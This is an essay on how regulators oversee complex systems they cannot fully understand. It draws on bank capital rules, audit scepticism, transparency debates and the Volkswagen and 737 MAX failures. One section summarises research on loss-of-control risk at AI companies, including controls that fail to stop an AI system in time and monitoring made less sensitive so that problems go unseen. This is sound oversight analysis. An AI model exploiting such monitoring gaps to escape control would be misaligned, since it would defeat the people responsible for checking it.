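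The EU's floor is 55 per cent in 2026 and rises gradually to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with special treatment for some loans until at least 2032. At 55 per cent, the floor for the bank in the example is 77, barely above the 76 from its own models. Britain will start on 1 January 2027 and finish phasing in the floor by 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

American negotiators insisted on a floor in 2017, according to *Europe's next chore*, but the US proposal of March 2026 has no general floor. For credit risk, the proposal goes further towards simplicity, because it would stop the largest banks from using their own models at all. It keeps models for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices, where Arnal and Lannoo warn that the standard calculation could sometimes serve as a ceiling on a bank's capital requirement instead of a floor. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that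 she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

European banks want a weaker floor, and the European Commission has consulted on whether to change it. According to Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, making the temporary relief permanent would cut requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* that the European Banking Authority aims to give advice on revising the capital rules before the end of the year. A rule that is simple to enforce is still open to lobbying, and the arguments about the floor's exceptions are already quite technical.

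A floor or a leverage ratio may also give riskier banks more reason to understate their risks. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, models banks that choose optimistic risk models on purpose. A leverage ratio restricts the safest banks, because their risk-based requirements are lowest. They lend less, so interest rates rise, and riskier banks then gain more by understating their risks and lending more. This result is theoretical and depends on banks choosing models strategically, which the German evidence suggests they do.

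Colliard prefers to penalise a bank whose losses are very unlikely under its own model. As with Grossman's warranty, the regulator can then judge the outcome without understanding how the bank made its prediction. The Basel rules have done this for market risk since 1996. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100, or two to three days in a trading year, and must hold more capital if they exceed it too often. Credit models usually predict defaults over a year, so it takes far longer to catch a bad one. If a model is wrong only about catastrophic losses, the bank may have failed by the time anyone finds out, making a penalty useless.

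Simple rules still require some understanding, because someone has to choose the standard weights, set the floor and notice when banks get around them. An AI regulator would struggle to copy the output floor, because there is no standard measure of a model's danger to compare with the developer's own assessment. The AI Act's computing threshold cannot serve as one, because the amount of computing used in training is only loosely related to danger.

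### Better officials and safer admissions

Hakenes and Schnabel also suggest closing the gap in sophistication between banks and their regulators, which in most countries would require paying regulators much more. In their example, raising the sophistication of limited officials from 0.5 to 0.7 would end bluffing. If banks then raised their own sophistication, the gap would reopen.

The European Central Bank's review of internal models between 2016 and 2021 shows that closer scrutiny can find many problems in models already in use. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of roughly 12 per cent for the models under review. At a requirement of 8 per cent, that amounts to €22 billion of capital. But large differences between banks' risk weights remained, so Arnal and Lannoo want a floor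 as well as supervisory review.

Protecting officials who admit that they don't understand would be much cheaper, and in the model it solves the whole problem. Hakenes and Schnabel recommend shielding officials from career pressure but do not say how. Only officials of limited ability need to admit that they don't understand, so the admission reveals their limits. An agency could avoid this by requiring all its officials, however able, to reject any argument that the firm has not explained well enough for a specified kind of reader, such as a trained examiner from another team, to understand. A rejection would then reveal nothing about the official who made it, and the firm would have to explain itself clearly.

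Such a rule would sometimes block a sound argument that is unavoidably complex. It would also not be enough by itself. German supervisors could already delay approval until they were comfortable, yet they still approved models that understated risk. They may have understood those models well enough but lacked the data to see the bias.

Higher pay could even make officials less honest. In the model, the more an official's salary depends on appearing competent, the more tempted they are to approve an argument they cannot follow. An agency that pays more for expertise should therefore test for it directly, as the physicists tested Collins, rather than infer it from how rarely its staff ask for help.

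## Trust for using a system and scepticism for overseeing it

Customers decide whether to rely on a product for their own purposes, while an official decides whether to accept the firm's claim that it is safe for everyone. The official may therefore have good reason not to accept the firm's safety argument, even when thousands of customers use the product every day without trouble.

### Calibrated trust

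Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much may rely on it when they shouldn't. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost their benefits.

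Trust should also vary with the task. Suppose a speech-recognition program gets 99 per cent of words right in a quiet room and 80 per cent in a noisy one. Someone who expects 95 per cent everywhere trusts it slightly too little in the quiet room and far too much in the noisy one. Similarly, a robotaxi passenger might have good reason to trust the car on city streets but not near a freeway work zone.

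None of this requires the user to know how the machine works. Lee and See think trust is most useful when a system is too complicated to understand fully. They also observe that trust "supplants supervision" when people cannot directly watch what is happening. This is convenient for a user, but a supervisor who relies on such trust is no longer supervising the system.

### Scepticism without hostility

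Auditors work for the companies whose accounts they check, so their rules spell out what scepticism involves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse, sets those rules in the United States. Its *AS 1000* (2024) defines professional scepticism as keeping "a questioning mind" and examining the evidence critically. Auditors have to weigh evidence that contradicts the company's managers as well as evidence that supports them, and consider their own possible bias. They must not settle for unpersuasive evidence or assume that the managers are either honest or dishonest.

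An official who assumes that a firm is lying is hostile to it, and will tend to dismiss sound evidence along with bad. Someone who expects every driverless car to crash, whichever firm built it, distrusts the technology in general. A sceptic should be able to say in advance what evidence would be convincing. In Waymo's case, that might be many drives through work zones that the California DMV had chosen, with no incursions.

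Treating a claim as unproven is also different from treating it as false. If auditors cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion on a company's accounts, they must say so or withdraw. An agency can postpone a permit until the evidence improves. But if the system is already in use, the agency has to decide what should happen in the meantime.

A good definition of scepticism does not guarantee that auditors practise it. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 2012 that the PCAOB was reminding auditors to be sceptical because it kept finding cases in which they had not been.

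### Two sound decisions about one system

Suppose a system has a million users and a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. Each user gets a benefit worth 10, but loses 500 if the flaw is present. Every copy is the same, so the flaw affects everyone or no one. On average, a user gains 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5.

A perfect inspection would cost 1,000,000. It would spare a user a net loss of 490 in one case out of 100, so it is worth only 4.9 to each user, and no user would pay for it alone. A million users could share the cost at 1 each, but anyone who refused to pay would still benefit from the result. Each user can therefore reasonably rely on the system without inspecting it.

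Now suppose that a million simultaneous failures overwhelm repair services and hospitals, which triples the total loss to 1,500 per user. The extra 1,000 falls on other people. An overseer who counts everybody's losses and allows the system without an inspection can expect 10 − 0.01 × 1,500 = −5 per user, or a loss of 5 million in all. With a perfect inspection, the overseer blocks the system only if it is flawed, and the expected result is 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 per user.

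The user and the overseer agree that the chance of a flaw is 1 per cent. They reach different decisions because the overseer counts losses that the user does not bear and can spread the cost of an inspection over a million people. If users bore those extra losses, they would also expect −5 and should not rely on the system without an inspection. Even when they do not bear them, a clean result helps users by raising their expected value from 5 to 10.

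### Effective challenge

Inspectors can find such a flaw only if they know the system well and have no reason to overlook its faults. In 2011, American regulators told banks to look for both qualities in the people who check their financial models. The Federal Reserve called this checking "effective challenge". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same approach, and its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

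According to this guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives if they work separately from the model's developers and their pay does not discourage criticism. They also need the technical knowledge to find faults and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected.

The FDIC also explains why a bank should not rely on a model's users to check it. Users often know a lot about how a model performs, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trading desk will probably complain if a model limits its trades by overstating their risk, but may not mention it if the model understates the risk. Users may also believe a model is safe because decisions based on it have made money.

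The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced on 17 April that regulators had replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and influence, but it drops the warning that users' criticism tends to be one-sided. Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for failing to follow the new guidance, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

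The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reports that the regulators promised to request information about banks' use of such systems "in the near future". They had a reasonable reason to wait, since the technology is changing quickly. But for now, their best description of informed scepticism does not cover the models that banks are likely to find hardest to understand.

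### The certainty trough

Independence and knowledge are hard to combine because the people who know a system's weaknesses best are often the ones who built it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related pattern while studying nuclear missile guidance. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) explains that people's confidence in a technology does not simply increase with their closeness to it.

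In MacKenzie's account, the builders are fairly uncertain because they know about the failed tests and the doubtful assumptions. People who are committed to the technology but did not build it are more certain. Outsiders who reject the technology or favour a rival are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the builders therefore has a trough at the committed users.

American long-range missiles show how this can happen. Engineers tested them by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity varies differently along the route. An engineer who had worked on the gravity correction would know how much it depended on estimates, but an officer who saw only the final accuracy figure would not.

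A regulator who relies on builders' summaries is likely to end up in the trough. Suppose an engineer reports that a system passed all 300 tests, but that the tests used an earlier version and left out bad weather. A manager shortens this to "300 tests, no failures", and an official reads in a briefing only that testing found no failures. Each statement is true, but the official knows much less than the engineer and sees fewer reasons for doubt.

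Regulators start with an advantage over committed users because they have no stake in the technology's success. Approving it may give them one, since a later failure would embarrass them. They can learn what doubts the builders had by reading the raw results and questioning the engineers who ran the tests. Competitors and disaffected employees can also help, though they have their own reasons to exaggerate a system's faults.

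The certainty trough is only a rough pattern. MacKenzie calls the diagram schematic, and the people who build a system can also be too confident in it. After years of work on a computer model, they may become attached to it, and a colleague who compares its output with observations may notice the errors sooner.

### Experts who never trust their tools

Weather forecasters seem to be an exception to the trough. They use computer models and instruments that other people built, so they should be confident in these tools if MacKenzie's pattern holds. But *The Dynamics of Trust in Cyberdomains* (Hoffman, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports that many expert forecasters immediately replied "Never!" when researchers asked whether they trusted their technology.

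The most likely explanation is that forecasters quickly find out when their tools are wrong. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's weather can check the result 365 times a year. If an official reviews five systems a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and approves them all, a flawed one will get through about once in 20 years, and the official might not learn of the flaw for years after that. Distance from the builders therefore matters less when users get frequent, clear feedback, which regulators rarely get.

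An agency could create some feedback by giving its reviewers submissions that contain known faults and counting how many they find. This would also give it an estimate of how good its inspections are.

The forecasters can give this answer and still use their tools. Hoffman and colleagues use the word "antitrust" for the certainty that technology will fail, frustrate its users and force them to find a way around it. They distinguish this from "skeptical trust", in which a person accepts that some of a machine's actions may be correct. They classify antitrust as unjustified, which seems harsh on a forecaster who expects problems, knows how to work around them and still produces a good forecast. But they also warn that experienced people can become jaded and distrust technology more than is warranted. An inspector who spends all day looking at failures runs the same risk.

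### What the public needs from overseers

Many people affected by AI never decide whether to use it. A bank may, for example, use AI to assess a loan application without the applicant knowing. Calibrated trust is of little use to these people. Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that the public cannot judge each AI system and should not have to. People need to know that someone with the right skills and authority can examine these systems and enforce decisions about them.

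In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares AI with food, aviation and medicines. People trust that a system regulates those three industries and punishes breaches, so they do not routinely worry about safety.

Knowles and Richards think explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies people must judge the system for themselves. The philosophers Onora O'Neill and C. Thi Nguyen have raised other doubts about public disclosure. Knowles and Richards still want developers to document their systems thoroughly, but mainly for expert auditors. They also want the public to be able to challenge AI in court, partly because the rulings would help establish what counts as trustworthy.

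Their argument draws on sociological theory, not on an experiment comparing the effects of explanations and oversight. It fits less well when people have a choice about AI than in the many cases when they have none. For example, a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI system's diagnosis still needs to know when the system tends to be wrong.

Knowles and Richards recommend that institutions draw attention to audits and announce when they have withdrawn harmful AI. But if the public cannot judge AI systems, it probably cannot judge the auditors either. A well-publicised but incompetent audit could reassure people as much as a good one, so somebody has to check the auditors.

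### Institutionalised distrust

Democracies have long dealt with a similar problem by dividing power between institutions that check one another. The criminologist John Braithwaite called this institutionalised distrust. In *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust* (1998), he argued that people should generally be ready to trust one another, while institutions should be designed so that nobody's power depends on trust alone. If a procedure requires a check, the people involved do not have to be suspicious of each other. A judge, for example, can overturn a minister's decision without believing the minister is corrupt.

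Braithwaite also preferred that guardians check one another rather than form a hierarchy, because nobody checks the person at the top of a hierarchy. For an AI regulator, this might mean that a court can review its decisions, a legislature can question its leaders and outside researchers can repeat its tests.

The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. Laux focused mainly on people who oversee particular AI systems, such as an official who reviews an automated decision about welfare benefits. These people may lack the skill or have poor incentives, so Laux proposed designing oversight on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. For instance, overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms and make decisions in groups.

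Some of these measures have drawbacks for a regulator. Moving examiners to a different firm every few years makes capture less likely, but each new examiner has to learn the firm's systems from the beginning. Group decisions are useful only if the members do not all make the same mistake.

In the million-user example, suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of flaws, never rejects a sound system and costs 1 per user. Sound systems contribute 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The chance that a system is flawed and gets through is 0.4 per cent, and the net loss is then 1,490, which subtracts about 6. After paying the reviewer, the agency can expect about 2.9 per user. The table compares this with its other options.

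| The agency's decision | Average result per user |
|---|---|
| Allow the system without an inspection | −5 |
| Block the system | 0 |
| Use one reviewer who catches 60 per cent of flaws | 2.9 |
| Use two such reviewers who rely on the same summary and miss the same flaws | 1.9 |
| Use two such reviewers who work from separate evidence and err independently | 5.5 |
| Use one perfect reviewer | 8.9 |

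If the two reviewers err independently, both will miss a flaw only 16 per cent of the time. If they read the same summary from the firm, the second reviewer may add expense without catching any more flaws. An agency that uses two reviewers should therefore have them collect or analyse evidence separately.

### Will sceptical regulators hear less?

Firms may tell a sceptical regulator less. If every admission leads to more questions, a firm has a reason to write less down, send lawyers to meetings and answer only what the law requires. The way inspectors treat firms may also affect compliance. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai (1994) found that compliance in Australian nursing homes improved more where managers felt that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This was not an experiment, so other differences between the homes may explain part of the result.

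In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and Braithwaite had already suggested how to combine cooperation with firmness. They proposed that regulators should usually start with persuasion and, if a firm does not cooperate, move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of its licence. If the firm starts to comply, the regulator becomes lenient again. They pictured these responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because regulators would use it most. If a regulator can only close a firm down, firms know that it will rarely do so over a minor breach.

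This approach lets a regulator doubt a firm's claims without punishing its honesty. It resembles "trust but verify", except that the regulator trusts people's willingness to cooperate but not their claims.

Suppose a firm discovers a flaw that would cost $10 million to fix, and the regulator has a 20 per cent chance of finding it without the firm's help. Leaving aside any harm from the flaw itself, the firm saves money by reporting it only if being caught would cost more than $50 million in total. If the regulator also fines firms $10 million for flaws they report themselves, that threshold doubles to $100 million. But if its inspectors can find half of all hidden flaws, and it does not fine firms that come forward, the threshold is only $20 million. A more expert regulator therefore gives firms a stronger reason to report flaws, provided it treats those that come forward more leniently than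 those it catches.

American aviation has protected people who report their mistakes since the 1970s. Pilots and other workers can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

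Responsive regulation works best when a regulator and a firm deal with each other repeatedly and early failures do limited damage. If the first serious failure could be irreversible, waiting to see whether the firm cooperates is too risky. The regulator can still reward firms for admitting problems, but it should inspect the system before allowing its use.

### Scepticism without comprehension

A sceptical official with little technical knowledge can still notice when a firm has left out results, refuse to let its launch date determine how long a review takes, ask an independent specialist to repeat the tests, and ask whether the firm tested the version it plans to release. Questions like this sometimes expose gaps that the firm's own staff had stopped noticing.

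But the official may not be able to judge the answers. If a firm admits it changed the system after testing but insists the change does not affect safety, someone has to know enough to tell whether that is true. Even Collins, who spotted the difference between LIGO's prototype and the full-size detectors, could not work out for himself whether any extra noise would be manageable.

Refusing systems at random does less good than blocking them all. In the million-user example, an official who cannot distinguish flawed systems from sound ones and rejects half of them halves the expected loss, from −5 to −2.5 per user. Blocking all of them brings it to zero. An inspection that costs 1 per user and never finds a flaw is worse than no inspection, because it brings the result to −6. To do better than blocking everything, the inspection has to catch at least 41 per cent of flaws.

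Blocking everything is also right only if the risk is high enough. If the chance of a flaw were 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, allowing the system without an inspection would produce an average gain of 2.5 per user, which a ban would lose. An official who does not understand the system will struggle to tell whether the chance is closer to 0.5 or 1 per cent.

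## Disclosure to the public and disclosure to specialists

An official who cannot tell a 0.5 per cent risk from a 1 per cent risk needs better information from the firm, and how frank the firm is depends partly on who else will read what it discloses. Two philosophers have argued that opening experts' work to the public can damage that work. If they are right, some disclosures should go only to readers trained to understand them.

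### Writing for the public, and acting for it

O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, warns that people may "massage the truth" when they know that everything they write will become public. A head teacher, for example, may write a reference too bland to be useful.

O'Neill's brief argument seems to rest on three premises. Experts often have reasons that outsiders would misunderstand or hold against them. They know that outsiders will read what they write. And they can change the written reason more easily than the decision. If all three are true, an expert who has to publish their reasons will make the same decision but give a different reason for it.

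O'Neill concludes that anyone who wants to restore trust should try to reduce deception rather than secrecy. She also observes that openness and public distrust grew over the same years. This observation is weak support by her own standards, because she argues in the same lectures that polls are poor evidence of whom people actually trust.

Twenty years later, Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argued that publicity can also change what experts do. The argument has four steps:

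1. Transparency to the public requires experts to justify their actions to people outside their field.
2. Many of the experts' real reasons are out of reach for those people.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that outsiders can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Some reasons take years of training to assess, such as those behind a judgement about a climate model. Others are hard to put into words. For example, a skilled paediatrician can see at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention.

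One of Nguyen's examples is the National Endowment for the Arts, which gives American public money to artists. Members of Congress who suspected favouritism complained that the plays it funded had done badly at the box office. The agency could have replied that a play was daring or original, but a politician could not have told whether this was a sincere judgement or an excuse for giving money to friends. Under such pressure, an agency might still choose plays on merit, but only from those that will sell a reasonable number of tickets. Or it might start choosing plays by how well they will sell, and then it would no longer need anyone who knows about theatre.

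Experts can invent reasons only when nobody can check them. Ticket sales were on the public record, so the agency could not misrepresent them. Better verification can therefore stop the deception that worries O'Neill but cause the intrusion that worries Nguyen, because experts who can no longer disguise their real reasons may stop acting on them.

### A hunch and a score

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company has read thousands of answers from a new model and feels that something is wrong with it. The model has passed every test, and she cannot say what the problem is, but she asks for a two-week delay. Her hunches are right one time in ten. A delay costs $2 million, and releasing a flawed model costs $50 million. Ten delays cost $20 million and prevent $50 million of harm, so the company should listen to her. But anyone reading a public log of the delays would see that the company found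 no flaw during nine of them.

If the company has to publish a reason for every delay, she might write "additional testing", which misleads readers but keeps the delay. Or she might not ask for the delay, because she could not defend the request. That would be worse, since the company would lose a net benefit of $30 million for every ten hunches she didn't act on.

The example works because her hunch is a reason for caution. A sceptical overseer should not accept a manager's feeling that a model is safe as evidence, however experienced the manager is. The intrusion argument therefore defends the freedom to delay a release better than the freedom to go ahead with one. Even delays need some check, because a manager could claim a hunch to hold up a rival team's product. Somebody also has to record how often such hunches prove right. If the engineer were right only one time in 100, her delays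 would cost four times what they saved.

Published scores can distort behaviour even when nobody has to explain a decision. For years the watchdog Charity Navigator rated American charities mainly on how little they spent on overheads such as staff and offices. Nguyen reports that this measure, which looked sensible to donors, pushed charities to cut overheads until they could not work properly. Law schools went further. Their administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other things they valued, but within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal.

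An AI company could do something similar with a safety score. Suppose its monitoring software raises 1,000 alerts a day about what its AI systems are doing, and staff can review 600 of them within an hour, so the company publishes a score of 60 per cent. Twenty of the alerts are real problems, and staff catch 12 within the hour and eight later. The company then makes the software less sensitive, so that it raises only 600 alerts, including 15 of the real problems. The score rises to 100 per cent. Staff now catch 15 problems within the hour, an improvement on 12, but they never see the other five.

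Publication only partly explains this. German banks gave their risk estimates to supervisors who had the power to check them, and still understated their risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold. A firm has a reason to improve any figure that brings it a reward, whoever reads it. Confidential disclosure helps only if the specialist sees enough of the underlying data to tell how the firm improved the figure.

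### Audits that become rituals

The usual remedy for a doubtful figure is an audit. Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when it spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. Power argues that auditors who cannot easily inspect the work tend to inspect the organisation's system for controlling it, and that organisations learn to produce the records auditors want.

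An auditor of the AI company might confirm that it has a written procedure for alerts, that staff signed off on every alert, and that its score of 100 per cent is correct. The audit would be accurate but would miss the five problems that no longer raise an alert.

O'Neill borrows Power's phrase "audit explosion" and gives an example of what audits can displace. British universities had long relied on external examiners, academics from elsewhere who judged students' work themselves. These examiners lost influence when a central system for assessing teaching quality was introduced. An audit can thus replace an expert check with one that is easier to carry out and record.

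Not every audit is a ritual. The European Central Bank's review of banks' internal models examined the models themselves and produced thousands of findings. Whether an audit is a ritual depends largely on whether the auditors examine what they are vouching for and know enough to find fault with it.

### What secrecy shelters

Both philosophers face the objection that bias and corruption thrive where nobody can see them. Nguyen accepts this and gives an example from philosophy. Departments used to hire largely on intuition about who was "good at philosophy", which helped keep the profession dominated by white men, and people needed plain numbers to see the pattern. To an outsider, corruption and subtle expert judgement can look the same. Nguyen therefore treats transparency as "rough medicine", best used occasionally and most justified when the stakes are high and the experts are likely to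 be biased.

AI developers fit that description better than theatre funders do, because they stand to make a lot of money from a release. Nguyen also accepts that the public has a particular claim to see inside COMPAS, the sentencing tool, since people who build such software have no special expertise in fairness. Likewise, an AI developer's engineers may know best how likely a failure is, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much risk other people should bear. The company should explain that decision publicly, even if it keeps some of the technical evidence private.

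"Transparency" also covers several demands. In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen distinguishes making information available, explaining it so that a particular audience can understand and judge it, and answering that audience's criticism. Metzen places Nguyen's objections under the demand for explanation. A company that only posts its raw test results, for example, does not have to invent a simple story about them.

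Each demand has its own dangers. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to give more biased advice because they have warned their audience. Experts who must answer hostile critics, as some climate scientists have had to, may understate their findings. Metzen considers these dangers plausible but leaves it to empirical research to establish how often they occur.

A regulator could also ask for results without asking for the reasoning, which Nguyen considers less intrusive. The engineer could then delay releases on a hunch as long as the company's safety record was good. This works for bridges, because anyone can see whether they stay up, but it works badly for an AI model whose worst failure might happen only once.

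Disclosure to another expert avoids much of the problem. The engineer can show a specialist the answers that worried her, and the specialist may notice the same thing. The engineer can also record each hunch, and her confidence in it, before anyone investigates. After a few years, the specialist would know whether her hunches are right one time in 10 or one time in 100. This resembles O'Neill's "intelligent accountability", in which people give an account of their work to others with the time and experience to assess it.

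Nguyen calls expert transparency the gentlest form of surveillance, but still surveillance. Even two groups of chemists have different instruments, projects and habits, so each may misjudge the other. A regulator's specialist will know a company's systems less well than its engineers do and may wrongly dismiss some of their hunches.

### A public summary and a confidential file

Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary and gives the full data to a specialist who agrees to keep it confidential. In June, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) recommended this arrangement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* for AI companies that use their own models to write code. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an AI system makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

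They applied three methods developed for other hazardous industries to an imaginary company pieced together from public documents. They used one method to look for gaps in a published plan of who controls what, and found that the plan named someone who could expand the use of an AI system but nobody who could restrict it. They used another to look for ways a control could fail to keep the system safe, such as a shutdown order that arrives after an AI system has done the damage.

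The remaining method is to examine how safeguards might weaken when everyone is doing their job and nobody is gaming a score. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that had never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while AI systems wrote more code. Each step would be reasonable, but together they would leave the company less able to catch a serious problem.

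A single document describing the safeguards would not reveal this kind of drift, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies regularly report measures of how the safeguards are working. The public would get totals or redacted figures, much as American state AI laws already let developers redact what they publish. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside contractor, would get the full operational data. Carlucci and colleagues do not divide the material item by item, but it might look like this:

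| Subject | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can pause or restrict an AI system | Each occasion when someone did so, or asked to |
| Monitoring | Share of AI activity monitored, and usual time from alert to intervention | Alert records, changes in sensitivity, and activities left unmonitored |
| Code review | Amount of AI-written code per reviewer | A sample of reviews for the auditor to repeat |
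| Exceptions to safety rules | Number and average age | What each one permits, who approved it and why |

The auditor could see from the confidential file that the company's perfect alert score came partly from less sensitive software. The public summary would show only the improvement.

Carlucci and colleagues want confidentiality because an attacker could exploit a list of unmonitored activities. The philosophers worry about what happens when ordinary readers judge expert work. This difference affects what the auditor should publish. An alert score may be useless to an attacker but still tempt the company to improve the score rather than the monitoring, so the auditor should publish the score with a judgement of whether monitoring has improved.

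The proposal is still untested. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data from any company, and they say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice.

### The price of confidentiality

Disclosing some information only to specialists requires the public to trust them. Knowles and Richards would accept that, since they think people mainly need to know that someone competent is checking. But Nguyen points out that relying on expert regulators only moves the choice between trust and transparency "up a level". Specialists who are closer to the firm understand it better, but the public has less reason to trust them.

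Confidential data also get fewer readers. Ho and colleagues found the mistake in the Los Angeles restaurant study 16 years after it was published because they could re-examine the evidence. If only one auditor had held the data, the mistake might have survived. An auditor may also find a fault that the company then ignores, without anyone outside knowing. To prevent this, the public summary could include how many changes the auditor asked for, how many the company made, and what data the company refused to hand over.

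Someone else must also be able to repeat the specialist's work, so the specialist has to keep the data and a record of the methods. O’Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, because every check eventually relies on somebody's honesty. But even a partial check can make carelessness risky. If a second team has a one in ten chance of repeating any given review, it has an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of 20 careless reviews. The team also needs enough expertise to recognise the carelessness.

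## Past failures of oversight: missing information, missing understanding, missing action

Official investigators' reports on disasters are the fullest public record of what regulators knew and when, because investigators can often read a regulator's confidential files and question the people who wrote them. A regulator that failed to prevent the harm may have lacked accurate information, the understanding to interpret it or the readiness to act on it, and many lacked more than one. The decisive shortcoming is the one whose correction would most likely have prevented the harm or cut it short.

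### Volkswagen's false test results

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had plenty of data on Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the data were false because the cars' software cut pollution during official tests. According to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. Those readings closely tracked the published test procedure. The EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, but repeating a test that the software could recognise produced the same false result.

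Outsiders found the problem without looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected European diesels sold in America to be clean. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three of them on the road and in a laboratory. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so neither faulty equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the difference.

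Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions for its cars' excess emissions. It recalled the cars, but the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the company admitted cheating in September 2015, after the EPA and CARB demanded an explanation. A week after formally accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for cheating software, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

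Regulators failed mainly because they lacked accurate information. More test results from Volkswagen would not have provided it, because regulators needed a measurement the company had not prepared for. They also needed engineers who could tell that the company's excuses did not explain the figures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward on the 737, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. On both flights a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS kept pushing it down until the pilots lost control.

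The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, knew that MCAS existed. In a letter quoted in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing points out that its employees repeatedly told the FAA about the system and called it "new".

The documents the FAA received would not have shown its engineers how MCAS worked, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Key details were hard to find, including which signals controlled MCAS and how far it could move the tail. Boeing had spread the description across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only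 a summary of the hazard analysis, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

Some of the information was also out of date. At first, MCAS could move the tail surface at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the panel found no sign that Boeing had updated the safety analysis. Hours after senior managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the change, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew.

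Boeing's employees left out some information on purpose. In June 2013 a group of them planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they worried that emphasising it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. It never told the FAA about the test, though no rule specifically required it to.

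The FAA had few people who could have combined the separate pieces of information. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept the approval of safety documents about MCAS for itself but later delegated that too.

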